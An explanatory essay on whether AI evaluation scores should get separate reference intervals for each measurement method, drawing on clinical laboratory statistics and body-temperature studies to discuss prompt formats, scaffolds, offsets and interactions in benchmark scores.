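# Should AI evaluation scores have separate reference intervals for each measurement method?

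## What a reference interval is, and why AI test scores might need one

A reference interval is the range of results that doctors expect from healthy people on a given test, and it depends on the method of measurement. *Normal Body Temperature* (Geneva, Cuzzo and colleagues, 2019) pooled 36 studies and reported ranges for healthy adults of 35.01–36.93 °C in the armpit and 36.32–37.76 °C in the rectum. A temperature of 37.5 °C is above the armpit range but within the rectal one, so a doctor can't interpret the number on a chart without knowing where it was measured.

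Scores on tests of AI models also depend on the test method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave 60 questions about social bias to several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the leading models of early 2026. GPT-5.2's answers were counted as safe 90.0% of the time when it chose from a list of options and 99.2% of the time when it answered the same questions in its own words. To judge whether GPT-5.2 is unusually biased for a model of its kind, a reader would also need to know comparable models' scores and the format used to get them. One way medicine handles this problem is to give each method its own normal range, which might also suit AI testing.

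### From "normal range" to reference interval

Before the 1960s, hospital laboratories mostly worked independently, and each based its "normal range" on whoever was available. The preferred subjects were medical students and laboratory workers, according to *An introduction to reference intervals (1)* (2009), an overview of the theory for laboratory staff. Laboratories rarely checked that these people were healthy or resembled the patients. The word "normal" was also ambiguous, since it can mean bell-shaped, common or healthy. For example, a blood cholesterol above 5.5 mmol/L may be common in a population and still be bad for the people who have it.

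According to the same overview, staff often compared a result from one method with a range from another. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) describes the opposite problem. Many ranges fitted only one laboratory's own patients and methods, so a patient who moved between regions could have results that could not be compared. AI testers could likewise compare a score with a range from a different method, or set ranges so specific to their own tests that their scores could not be compared with anyone else's.

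Ralph Gräsbeck and N.-E. Saris presented the replacement at a congress in 1969. The new principle was that doctors should compare a measurement with values from proper control subjects. In *The evolution of the reference value concept* (2004), Gräsbeck recalls that he had become sceptical of "normal values" because the term was ambiguous, and that he had noticed how often laboratory results depart from the bell curve. The new idea took time to gain acceptance. As Westgard QC's *The latest on Reference Values and Reference Intervals* summarises his account, the profession was satisfied with normal values, and the reformers had to admit that a person can be ill from one point of view and well from another.

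In 1986 the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry agreed on definitions that laboratories still use. A reference individual is someone whom testers select by stated criteria. The reference population is all possible individuals who meet those criteria. It is usually hypothetical, so testers measure a sample. By convention, the reference interval covers the central 95% of results, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. For bell-shaped data, that is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

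The federation's definition of a reference population does not mention health, so a laboratory may set an interval for sick people, provided it states who they are. This matters for AI because nobody agrees on what a healthy model would be, but a tester could at least state which models were in the sample.

By construction, the 95% convention also puts one healthy person in twenty outside the interval on any single test. Timbrell reproduces the calculation for ten independent tests. The chance that all ten results fall inside is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about four healthy people in ten would have at least one "abnormal" result. Real tests are rarely independent, so the true figure will differ. But a developer who ran twenty benchmarks on an ordinary model should still expect about one score to fall outside its interval.

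### Decision limits

A decision limit is a cut-off that someone chooses because of what follows from crossing it, regardless of how common the value is. A standard example is the blood-glucose threshold for diabetes, which Gounden and Moodley (2025), in *What's in a number*, trace to three fairly small studies that followed people for three to eight years to see who developed retinal damage. In 1997 an expert panel of the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting threshold from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L. The panel was revising a judgement about risk, which it could do even if healthy people's glucose had not changed.

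A person's test result can fall inside the reference interval and still be high enough to call for treatment. The *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China* found that the upper reference limits for total cholesterol, triglycerides and uric acid were all above the corresponding decision limits.

If an AI developer adds safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking skill, that score is a decision limit. It should stay the same even if every model comes to pass it. A reference interval built from current models would rise as models improved, so it would be a poor guide to danger. But Gounden and Moodley point out that both reference intervals and decision limits depend on the analytical method used and may not carry over to another.

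### How testers produce an AI score

Testers start with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They put each item in a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and choose an answer format, such as multiple choice or free text. They may send the prompt straight to the model or run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. They also limit the reasoning time, number of attempts or computing budget. Finally, a human, a simple program or another language model marks the output.

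These choices, together with the model version, tools, access route and date, make up the configuration. Elicitation is the work of trying to get a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or more computing.

It is hard to change one of these parts alone. In Gringras's comparison of formats, a program read off the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the free-text answers. The gap of 9.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 therefore reflects differences in both format and scorer. Scaffolds can also alter the format. Gringras tested a "map-reduce" scaffold, which breaks a question into pieces, sends each piece to a separate model call and merges the replies. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so in most of those calls the model handled a multiple-choice question as an open one.

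Benchmarks also differ in purpose. Capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects, measure what a model can do, while safety benchmarks measure whether it behaves acceptably. Gringras's safety benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A benchmark's purpose affects which measurement method is appropriate. A poor capability score may only mean that the test failed to draw out what the model can do, so a tester who wants to know the model's limits has good reason to take its best result. A model's best behaviour matters much less in a safety test, where the concern is how it behaves in ordinary use or under pressure. A normal range for safety scores would therefore have to come from conditions close to those in which people use the model.

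### Offsets and interactions

Whether a separate interval can repair a difference between methods depends on the shape of the difference. An offset is a method difference that is about the same for every subject. Suppose two people have these readings:

- Person A: 36.0 °C in the armpit, 37.0 °C in the rectum, a gap of 1.0 °C.
- Person B: 36.4 °C in the armpit, 37.4 °C in the rectum, a gap of 1.0 °C.

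A doctor can add one degree to any armpit reading, or keep two intervals a degree apart, and lose nothing either way. With an interaction, the size or direction of the difference depends on the subject. Gringras's results on 70 sycophancy questions contain a clear case, where a higher score means less sycophancy:

- GPT-5.2: 57.1% with options, 60.0% in free text, a gap of 2.9 points.
- Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model: 42.1% with options, 75.0% in free text, a gap of 32.9 points.

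The average of the two gaps is 17.9 points. Adding that to the multiple-choice scores would predict 75.0% for GPT-5.2 and 60.0% for Opus 4.6, which is exactly the wrong way round. Separate intervals for the two formats would avoid this error, because each score would be compared with others from the same format. They would not show which model is less sycophantic, since GPT-5.2 leads in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other.

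### A proposal to define normal behaviour for AI models

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) calls directly for baseline ranges in AI testing. Jeong, who trained in medicine, proposes a research programme for describing, diagnosing and treating faults in AI models much as clinicians do with patients.

The call grew out of a mistaken diagnosis. Jeong had run a simulated economy called Agora-12, in which 720 agents built on four models traded, negotiated and tried to survive. Agents built on Mistral 7B, a small open model, survived 95% of the time when their instructions cast them as citizens and 15% of the time when cast as merchants. Jeong first classed this as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis. The paper compares the finding to an irregular heartbeat that appears only when the patient is on a treadmill. The irregularity is real, but in an otherwise healthy heart it may be only a trait.

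The paper's section "The Absence of Normal" explains that Agora-12 compared models with one another but never established baseline ranges for healthy behaviour. It could show that Mistral was more reactive than Claude Haiku, but not how far Mistral stood from the average of similar models. Without such a baseline, Jeong writes, "every observation is equally remarkable and none is diagnostic". Mistral's two survival rates also came from one model under two sets of instructions, so a single normal range for "Mistral's survival rate" would have had to cover both, a point the section does not pursue.

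Jeong's remedy is an examination protocol with four axes. Reactivity is how much a model's output changes when the wording, language or framing of the input changes. Compliance is how closely its behaviour follows instructions, including conflicting ones. Sociality is how much of a model's output deals with users and other agents beyond the task itself. Resilience is how well performance holds up under overload, contradiction or attack. The protocol runs each of its 12 measurement units in three scenarios to separate stable traits from reactions to one situation. Jeong would apply it to many models under standard conditions and derive the normal ranges from the results. The axes describe temperament, so these ranges would not directly cover capability scores or most existing safety benchmarks.

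Jeong acknowledges that, as of March 2026, nobody had validated the protocol at scale, established the normal ranges or tested whether two examiners would reach the same result. The planned pilot would include at least eight to ten models, whereas the clinical chemists' federation recommends at least 120 reference individuals. One of the paper's criteria for a disorder is also departure from the model's own baseline "rather than from a population norm", which would make population ranges less important than "The Absence of Normal" suggests.

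A month later, a follow-up paper, *MTI* (Jeong, 2026), measured ten small open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all with their default instructions and with random variation in the output switched off. The cut-offs between "high" and "low" came from the same ten models they were used to classify. Jeong acknowledges this circularity and calls the cut-offs provisional. Moving them by 0.05 would reclassify two or three models on the axes with borderline cases. The study included no large commercial models and used only one configuration, so it cannot show whether a second configuration would need its own cut-offs.

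Among the nine models trained to follow instructions, reactivity, or how much a change in a prompt's wording alters a model's output, ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. If models differ this much, a change of prompt is more likely to shift their scores by different amounts (an interaction) than by the same amount (an offset). This is only a hint, because reactivity measures changes in vocabulary and length, not whether the answers got better or worse.

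### Matching clinical terms to AI terms

The comparison with medicine needs a counterpart in AI evaluation for each source of variation in a temperature reading. Each match below is an assumption that evidence could disprove.

| In medicine | In AI testing | Assumption to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Body site | Elicitation method | A change of method shifts every model's score by a similar amount |
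| Device | Scorer | Two scorers that mark the same answers differ by a steady amount |
| Hour of day | Time of query | Scores under one model name vary over time in a pattern that testers can learn |
| Age group | Model class | Models of one class are alike enough to share an interval |

The analogy depends most on the match between body site and elicitation method, which also looks like its weakest part. Thermometers in the armpit and the rectum both respond to the heat of one body, but a multiple-choice question and its free-text version may test different abilities, recognising a good answer and producing one. If so, the comparison with body sites weakens.

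### Three separate questions

"Does the method matter?" is too vague to settle what testers should do. It divides into three questions, and a yes to one does not carry a yes to the next:

1. Must a published score come with the method that produced it?
2. Must readers compare scores only within one method?
3. Must each method have its own reference interval?

Reporting the method is the easiest of these demands to meet, and the other two can't be met without it. Jeong already asks for something similar by saying that every finding about a model should include the conditions under which the examiner observed it.

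Banning comparison across methods is a stronger requirement than having separate intervals. The ban would be unnecessary if the methods' scores differed by a reliable offset, because readers could convert one score into the other. Since the early 2000s, medical laboratories have worked to harmonise their assays so that they can share intervals and decision limits, although Gounden and Moodley still consider the lack of harmonisation a considerable obstacle.

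Separate intervals take the most work, since someone has to measure a reference population under every method. Clinical laboratories already do much of this work. Abadie explains in *Laboratory Reference Ranges* that accredited laboratories in the United States must establish or validate their own ranges, and that doctors should read a result against the range of the laboratory that ran the test. But many uses of a test don't need an interval, which is necessary only for judging whether a result is unusual for patients or models of that kind. A doctor following a tumour marker compares the patient's result with last month's. A developer who wants to know whether a new model beats the old one can run both in the same configuration, and one who wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to release needs a decision limit instead.

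## Statistical rules for setting an interval and for splitting it

The usual guide to setting a reference interval is *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), known in laboratories as EP28-A3c. Its publisher, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), is a non-profit that writes laboratory standards by consensus. In outline, a laboratory chooses its reference individuals, fixes the conditions of measurement, measures everyone and deals with outliers. It then takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval's limits and calculates a confidence interval for each.

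In *Reference intervals for intact FGF 23 in healthy Korean adults*, Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) went through these steps for a hormone that controls phosphate in the body. Different manufacturers' tests for the hormone give different readings, and no reference method exists to reconcile them, so the team needed an interval for one machine. They began with leftover blood from 389 adults who had come for health checks. They excluded people with kidney disease, cancer and several other conditions, and used only samples taken in the morning after an overnight fast.

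Mistakes in choosing people distort the limits of the interval most. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* (Davis and Hamilton, 2021), a guide for eye clinics, gives the example of a sample of 100 people, where the lower limit is the third-lowest value. Three people with an undetected disease that lowers the measurement are enough to set that limit. In a sample of 100 AI scores, three crashed runs could do the same.

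An interval also has to be set under the same conditions as ordinary use. In an article for ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, Dustin Bunch of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio describes a mismatch in chromium testing. Bunch's laboratory set its interval with blood from the last of seven tubes, after the chromium from the steel needle had washed out. Routine patients gave only one tube, so their results ran higher than those used to set the interval. An AI developer would make the same mistake by setting an interval with carefully tuned prompts and then applying it to scores from casual ones.

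Cho and colleagues then removed three outliers, at 16.0, 16.5 and 146.7 pg/mL. However, Ichihara and Boyd (2010) report in *An appraisal of statistical procedures used in derivation of reference intervals* that CLSI's policy is to keep all values, because no outlier test works for every distribution. An extreme result may come from a healthy but unusual person.

With 386 people left, the team sorted the results and read off the percentiles, which gave an interval of 28.0 to 100.3 pg/mL. The 90% confidence interval was 25.8–31.9 for the lower limit and 96.3–109.2 for the upper limit. A patient's result of 105 is above the reference interval, but within the confidence interval for its upper limit.

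Percentiles work for data of any shape, but the 1.96-standard-deviation shortcut requires a bell curve. Scores on an easy AI benchmark bunch up near 100%. If models averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the shortcut would put the upper limit at 102.8%, which is higher than any model can score.

### Why laboratories want 120 people

The usual minimum is 120 reference individuals for each group that gets its own interval. Davis and Hamilton explain that this is the smallest sample that allows an exact confidence interval around each limit without assuming how the data are distributed.

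For a 90% confidence interval around the lower limit, a laboratory must be 95% sure that at least one person in its sample falls below the true 2.5th percentile, because otherwise the confidence interval has no lower end. The chance that none of n people falls below it is 0.975^n, which first drops below 5% at 119 people. Laboratories round this up to 120. With 120 people, the lower limit is the third-lowest value, and its confidence interval runs from the lowest value to the seventh-lowest. A laboratory could estimate the 2.5th percentile from only 39 people, but the limits would be the lowest and highest values in the sample, so one odd result could set either of them.

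Ichihara and Boyd consider a sample of 120 people "far from optimal". In their simulations, the 95% margin of error on the upper limit was about 0.39 standard deviations with 120 people and 0.2 with 400. They want 400 for an interval that many laboratories will share. Each group with its own interval needs its own 400, so separate intervals for men and women would take 800 people, and separate intervals for each sex in four age bands would take 3,200.

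Splitting a sample without enlarging it also makes each interval less certain. Davis and Hamilton recommend that the confidence interval of a limit be less than 20% as wide as the reference interval. In the hormone study, the upper limit's confidence interval was 18% as wide as the reference interval for the full sample. When Cho and colleagues gave people in their twenties a separate interval, the figure rose to 26% for the 124 younger people and just over 20% for the 262 older ones.

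Splitting by method requires fewer subjects than splitting by sex, because the same models can take a test in several formats. Three formats would need 120 models, each tested three times, instead of 360 models. Finding even 120 suitable models would still be a problem.

### Borrowing an interval

A laboratory that can't recruit 120 people can adopt an interval from elsewhere. It checks that the original population and method resemble its own, then measures about 20 of its own reference individuals. Under CLSI's guide to verification, the interval passes if no more than two of the 20 results fall outside it, provided that the original study had at least 120 people. According to Davis and Hamilton, if three or four fall outside, the laboratory tests another 20 people and accepts the interval if no more than two of the new results fall outside.

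Checking existing intervals takes much less work than establishing new ones. In *Verification of the Canadian Laboratory Initiative on Paediatric Reference Intervals (CALIPER)*, researchers checked 51 intervals for ferritin and 11 hormones with blood from 295 Croatian children and adolescents. The first round of checking needs 20 results per interval, or 1,020 in total, while establishing the same intervals from scratch would need 120 per interval, or 6,120.

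The check is also weak. If the borrowed interval is correct, three or more of the 20 people will still fall outside it about 7.5% of the time. If 10% of local people fall outside the interval, twice as many as should, it will still pass the first round about two times in three. An interval that is much too wide will almost always pass.

When a laboratory changes methods, it measures at least 40 people with both the old and the new method and checks how well the paired results fit a straight line. Davis and Hamilton set the threshold at an r² of 0.7, where r² is the share of the variation in one set of results that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. If the results meet the threshold and the line has a slope near one and little offset, the laboratory keeps the old interval. If the slope or offset matters clinically, it converts the old limits with the line's equation.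 It needs a new interval only if the results miss the threshold. The 40 people need not be healthy, so AI testers could use any 40 models that cover a wide range of scores.

Medical laboratories therefore first try to convert results between the old and new methods, and set a separate interval only as a fallback. But an r² of 0.7 is a lenient standard because it leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. For bell-shaped data, the 95% margin of error on one person's converted result is then about 1.1 standard deviations either way, which is more than a quarter of the width of the reference interval.

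### The Harris–Boyd rule

Laboratories also need a rule for deciding when two groups differ enough to have separate intervals. The best-known one comes from Harris and Boyd (1990), in *On dividing reference data into subgroups to produce separate reference ranges*. The laboratory first calculates

z = |mean1 − mean2| / √(s1²/n1 + s2²/n2)

where s is each group's standard deviation and n is its size. An ordinary significance test would count the difference as significant once z passed 1.96. The Harris–Boyd rule has a higher bar, which rises with the size of the sample:

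critical value = 3 × √(average n / 120)

The critical value is 3 for groups of 120 people and 6 for groups of 480. The laboratory splits the interval if z exceeds this value, or if one group's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's, regardless of their means.

The Harris–Boyd threshold for z must rise with sample size because z does too, and with enough people even a trivial difference becomes significant. The two increases cancel out. Ichihara and Boyd calculate that, for two groups of equal size and spread, a laboratory should split the interval when the means differ by more than 0.387 standard deviations, however many people it measured. That is about the margin of error on a single limit estimated from 120 people.

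Harris and Boyd justified the high threshold by showing that separate ranges do little to reduce the variation between people, even when the difference between the means is highly significant. At a difference of 0.387 standard deviations, the spread of the combined group is only about 2% larger than that of either group alone, so separate intervals would hardly be narrower. They added that where there is a clear physiological reason to distinguish two groups, a laboratory may still need to split them so that the right share of each falls outside the limits.

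*Genotype-specific reference interval of haptoglobin tests in a Chinese population* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both a shared interval and separate ones for haptoglobin, a blood protein. The difference between men and women was significant, but its z value of 4.12 was below the critical value of 6.69, so the sexes shared an interval. The z values for the three main genotypes ranged from 10.2 to 17.9, above the critical value of 6.60, so each genotype got its own interval. The upper limit was 2.19 g/L for one genotype and 1.51 g/L for another, so a result of 1.8 g/L would be ordinary for a person with the first and high for a person with the second. The team had only 86 people with the rarest of the three genotypes and had to add 34 more to reach 120.

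Papers apply different versions of the rule. According to Ichihara and Boyd, Harris and Boyd later suggested a constant of 5 instead of 3. This raises the threshold from 0.387 to 0.645 standard deviations. Prenesti, Berto and colleagues (2021), in *Dysmetabolisms Can Affect Total Antioxidant Capacity (TAC) of Human Plasma*, used 5 and still found that men and women needed separate intervals. Cho and colleagues kept the 3 but used the total number of people in the formula instead of the average per group. This gave a critical value of 5.38 for comparing men and women, just above their z of 5.17, so they kept the sexes together. Using the average would have lowered the critical value to 3.80 and led them to split the sexes. Because the choice of formula can change the result, it is worth checking before borrowing a paper's decision about splitting.

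### Lahti's rule

A later rule, from Lahti and colleagues, directly uses the percentage of each subgroup that falls beyond the limits. If two subgroups share an interval, about 2.5% of each should fall beyond each limit. A laboratory splits the interval if more than 4.1% or less than 0.9% of a subgroup falls beyond either limit.

*Defining new reference intervals for serum free light chains* (Long, Indridason and colleagues, 2022) applied Lahti's rule to a blood test for early signs of myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Weak kidneys raise the result. With one interval for everyone with reduced kidney function, more than half of those with the weakest kidneys would have had an abnormal reading on one of the two proteins measured. The researchers split the interval by kidney function, but the weakest group had too few people for its own interval, so they merged it with the next one. Ichihara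 and Boyd describe the need for large samples as a general drawback of Lahti's rule, which depends on the tails of the distribution, where estimates are least stable.

For bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread, the two rules give nearly the same result when the Harris–Boyd constant is 5. The laboratory then splits the interval once the means differ by 0.645 standard deviations, which puts about 4.1% of the higher group and 0.9% of the lower group above the shared upper limit. With a constant of 3, it would already split when those shares are about 3.6% and 1.4%. Choosing between 3 and 5 therefore means deciding how unevenly a shared interval may treat the two groups.

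### The rules applied to body temperature

We can apply the Harris–Boyd rule to the pooled averages from Geneva and colleagues. Rectal readings averaged 37.04 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.36 across 618 readings. Armpit readings averaged 35.97 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.48 across 551. The difference is 1.07 °C and the denominator of z is √(0.36²/618 + 0.48²/551), or 0.0251, so z is 42.7. The average group size is 584.5, which gives a critical value of 3 × √(584.5/120), or 6.6. Since z exceeds the critical value, rectal and armpit readings need separate intervals under the rule.

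| Comparison | Difference in means (°C) | z | Critical value with 3 | Critical value with 5 | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum and armpit | 1.07 | 42.7 | 6.6 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Mouth and ear | 0.07 | 6.6 | 17.0 | 28.4 | No |
| Men and women | 0.04 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 | No |
| Under 60 and 60 or over | 0.19 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 27.7 | Only with 3 |

None of the pairs has standard deviations that differ by a factor of 1.5. All four differences are statistically significant, but only the difference between rectal and armpit readings clearly calls for separate intervals, so a significant difference between two methods is not enough to justify an interval for each. In AI testing, a tester can rerun models thousands of times and find a significant difference between almost any two prompts, so the tester also needs to know how large the difference is compared with the spread among models.

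The age groups are a borderline case, and Lahti's rule gives a more detailed answer. If temperatures in both groups follow a bell curve, about 4% of the older adults and 0.1% of the younger ones would fall below a shared lower limit. Above a shared upper limit, the figures would be about 3% and 2%. Under Lahti's rule, a laboratory would set separate lower limits for detecting dangerously low temperatures but could keep one upper limit for fever.

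These results are only an illustration, because the pooled readings come from different people, thermometers and decades, and the reviewers had to estimate some of the standard deviations. Armpit readings, which are the lowest of all, also skew the comparison of men and women, because the table includes them for 93 women but for no one identified as a man. Without those 93 readings, the women's average rises from 36.65 to 36.74 °C, above the men's 36.69.

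Ichihara and Boyd describe the same problem in a study of the antibody IgG. Women seemed to have higher levels than men, but smokers had lower levels than non-smokers, and more of the men smoked. The sexes did not differ among smokers or among non-smokers. An AI tester could misjudge the effect of scaffolds in the same way. If developers mostly use elaborate scaffolds on their strongest models, scores with those scaffolds will be higher even if the scaffolds have no effect.

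Some differences are also poorly suited to separate intervals. Bunch points out in the ADLM article that a child who turns ten can move into a new age band, and so a new interval, without having changed much. A limit that varies smoothly with age avoids this jump. The computing budget of an AI test is also continuous, so a curve of expected scores at each budget might work better than separate intervals for "low effort" and "high effort".

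### What separate intervals cannot repair

A score can be written as the sum of four parts: the average across all subjects and methods, the subject's own level, the method's average effect (the offset), and an effect specific to that subject under that method (the interaction). Separate intervals remove the offset because each interval is centred on its own method's results, but they do not remove the interaction.

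Suppose models average 70 on the multiple-choice version of a test and 80 on the free-text version, with a standard deviation of 10 on each. The intervals are roughly 50 to 90 for multiple choice and 60 to 100 for free text. A model that scores 48 on multiple choice and 58 on free text is unusually low on both. If its free-text score were 85 instead, it would be unusually low on one version and above average on the other. As with the sycophancy scores, no adjustment to the intervals can settle that disagreement.

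Neither partitioning rule can detect an interaction, since both compare whole groups of results. Two formats could have the same mean and standard deviation, and so share an interval under either rule, yet rank the models in opposite orders. A decision not to split therefore doesn't mean that two methods are interchangeable. A tester has to run the same models through both methods to find that out, as laboratories do with their 40 patients, and should do so before considering separate intervals.

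### The cost of many tests

Every interval also adds a chance of a false alarm. For a healthy subject, the chance of at least one result outside its 95% interval rises from about 40% with ten independent tests to 64% with 20 (1 − 0.95^20). Three or more results outside their intervals would be better evidence of a problem, since only about 7.5% of healthy subjects would have that many in 20 tests.

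Separate intervals for each method can lead to more false alarms. A developer who ran 20 benchmarks in three formats and judged each score against its own interval would have 60 chances of a false alarm. If the scores were independent, an ordinary model would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. To correct that figure for related scores, the developer would have to know how closely the scores are related.

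Davis and Hamilton advise clinics to run only the tests a patient needs, and to prefer independent tests that distinguish sick people from healthy ones well. The alternative is to widen the intervals so that each holds 99.7% of healthy results, which would reduce the chance of any false alarm across 20 independent tests to 5%. A laboratory would then need about 2,300 reference individuals, by the same arithmetic that gives the minimum of 120.

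## Thermometer studies and the rules for calling a fever

Thermometry shows how separate normal ranges work in practice, because doctors have long taken temperatures at several body sites. The averages in the worked example for the Harris–Boyd rule come from Geneva and colleagues, who searched the literature from 1935 to 2017 for studies of healthy adults and found 36, with 9,227 readings from 7,636 people. Each normal range in the table is the average plus or minus two standard deviations.

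| Site | Studies | Readings | Average (°C) | Normal range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 13 | 618 | 37.04 | 36.32–37.76 |
| Ear | 9 | 2,462 | 36.64 | 35.76–37.52 |
| Mouth | 33 | 5,257 | 36.57 | 35.73–37.41 |
| Armpit | 5 | 551 | 35.97 | 35.01–36.93 |

The ranges for the ear and mouth are nearly the same. Those for the armpit and rectum overlap only between 36.32 and 36.93 °C, so more than half of healthy rectal readings would be above the healthy range for the armpit. The top of the armpit range is also just below 37.0 °C, the well-known average armpit temperature that the German physician Carl Wunderlich reported in 1868.

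The armpit range comes from only five studies, and one group of 74 women, aged 39 to 59, has a large effect on it. They averaged 36.98 °C in the rectum but only 34.39 °C in the armpit, a gap of 2.59 °C. The gap for younger women in the same study was 1.18 °C. Leaving the 74 women out of both averages reduces the difference between rectum and armpit across the whole review from 1.07 to about 0.83 °C. One unusual model could shift an AI baseline built from a handful of models just as much.

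People aged 60 or over were cooler than younger adults at all four sites, with differences ranging from 0.16 °C in the rectum to 0.32 °C in the mouth. Geneva and colleagues advise doctors to use lower normal ranges for older patients, who often can't raise a strong fever when ill. Sex made almost no difference, though women were slightly warmer than men in the ear. The sexes were equal in the rectum.

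### Two readings from one person

Most people in the review had their temperature taken at only one site, so the averages are weak evidence of how well a person's armpit temperature predicts their rectal temperature. To measure that, researchers need to take both readings from each person within a few minutes and subtract one from the other, which is called a paired comparison. The average difference is the offset, and the standard deviation of the differences measures how much the gap varies. The limits of agreement are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that should contain 95% of the differences.

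Two methods can give similar averages and still give very different readings for the same person. Gasim, Musa and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of tympanic temperature measurement using an infrared tympanic membrane thermometer*, compared armpit and ear readings from 174 emergency patients. The armpit averaged 37.29 °C and the ear 37.38 °C, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the limits of agreement ran from −1.54 to 1.36 °C, so a patient with an armpit reading of 37.5 °C could have an ear reading anywhere from about 36.1 to 39.0 °C.

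The laboratory rules for intervals conflict on these results. Under the Harris–Boyd rule, the two methods would share a single interval because their averages and standard deviations are so similar. But the correlation between the paired readings was 0.70, so r² is 0.49, which is below the r² threshold of 0.7 for converting limits from one method to another. A laboratory that switched methods would therefore have to set a new interval.

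Wide limits of agreement can come from random error or from an interaction between person and method. Random error, such as from a badly placed thermometer, changes from one reading to the next. In an interaction, some people's armpits are consistently cooler relative to their ears than other people's. Averaging several readings reduces the random error but not the interaction. A study that takes one reading per method from each person can't separate the two, and neither can an AI tester who runs each model once in each format.

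### Correcting for the average difference

Pecoraro, Petri and colleagues (2020), in *The diagnostic accuracy of digital, infrared and mercury-in-glass thermometers*, reviewed 46 studies of 12,602 patients, most of them children. They used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. For example, if some studies compare armpit readings with rectal readings and others compare ear readings with rectal readings, researchers can estimate the difference between armpit and ear readings.

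Digital thermometers in the armpit read 0.67 °C lower on average than mercury thermometers in the rectum (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.98 °C). Infrared ear thermometers read 0.22 °C lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

A nurse could therefore add 0.67 °C to every armpit reading to correct for the average difference from rectal readings. But in the three studies that compared the two methods directly, individual differences typically fell within 1.16 °C either side of the average. An armpit reading of 37.0 °C would convert to a rectal temperature of about 37.7 °C, with a 95% range from 36.5 to 38.8 °C. That range is 2.3 °C wide, compared with 1.4 °C for the normal rectal range. A patient with this converted reading could be healthy and rather cool, or have a clear fever.

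The average difference may also differ between hospitals. Pecoraro and colleagues estimated that variation between studies adds almost ±0.8 °C of uncertainty to any prediction of the average difference in a new study.

Some of the scatter is unrelated to the body site. When nurses took rectal temperatures with both mercury and digital thermometers, the two gave the same reading on average, but in the one study that reported the spread, individual readings differed by up to 0.70 °C in either direction. Pecoraro and colleagues recommend taking more readings when an important decision depends on the temperature.

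Turnbull, Putnam and colleagues (2024), in *So, what's best?*, tested whether correcting for the average difference helps doctors find fevers. At Masanga Hospital in Sierra Leone, they took 824 sets of readings from 562 patients, each with a rectal reading for comparison. Armpit readings averaged 0.80 °C below rectal readings. The printed limits of agreement, −2.60 to 1.85 °C, are probably a misprint, since their midpoint should be 0.80 °C. A lower limit of −0.26 °C would fit, and would put the limits about 1.05 °C either side of the average, close to the figure from Pecoraro and colleagues.

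The rectal thermometer showed a fever of 38.0 °C or more in 133 of the 824 readings. Adding 0.80 °C to each armpit reading and applying the 38.0 °C limit is the same as lowering the armpit limit to 37.2 °C. Turnbull and colleagues also tried an armpit limit of 37.5 °C, which a World Health Organization (WHO) study group had recommended. The approximate counts below are calculated from their percentages.

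| Armpit limit for fever | Fevers found (of 133) | Fevers missed | False alarms (of 691) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.0 °C | 54 | 79 | 1 |
| 37.5 °C | 85 | 48 | 15 |
| 37.2 °C (full correction) | 106 | 27 | 48 |

The full correction found almost twice as many fevers as the uncorrected limit, but nearly a third of its alarms were false. Moving the limit further would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, because the correction doesn't remove the individual differences. Whether finding more fevers justifies more false alarms depends on the purpose. A hospital screening for Ebola might accept 48 false alarms to find 52 more fevers, but a clinic short of beds might not.

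The Sierra Leone results also show that naming the body site is not enough to define the method. Two forehead thermometers differed by an average of 0.63 °C on the same patients, nearly as much as armpit and rectal readings did. The researchers had adjusted one of them upwards, as its maker advised, which may explain the gap. They found 37% and 41% of fevers with the two devices. The hospital's triage nurses, using a forehead thermometer as usual, found only about 20%, although the small number of cases makes this figure uncertain. A normal range for "forehead temperature" would cover all of these readings, just as a range for "multiple choice" would cover scores from many different prompts.

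One of the ear thermometers stopped working in hot rooms and gave an error message 168 times. It detected 71% of the fevers among the patients it could measure, but only 47% of all fevers. When a run crashes, AI testers similarly have to choose whether to leave it out or count it as a failure.

### Time of day

Body temperature also rises and falls over the day. *Body temperature abnormalities in non-neurological critically ill patients* (Kushimoto, Yamanouchi and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which researchers took more than 700 oral readings from 148 healthy adults. Temperatures were lowest at 6 a.m. and highest between 4 and 6 p.m., and the 99th percentile rose from 37.2 °C in the early morning to 37.7 °C in the late afternoon. The researchers therefore proposed defining a fever as a reading above 37.2 °C in the morning or above 37.7 °C in the afternoon. These thresholds are in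 effect the upper limits of two reference intervals, except that each leaves 1% of healthy readings above it instead of the usual 2.5%.

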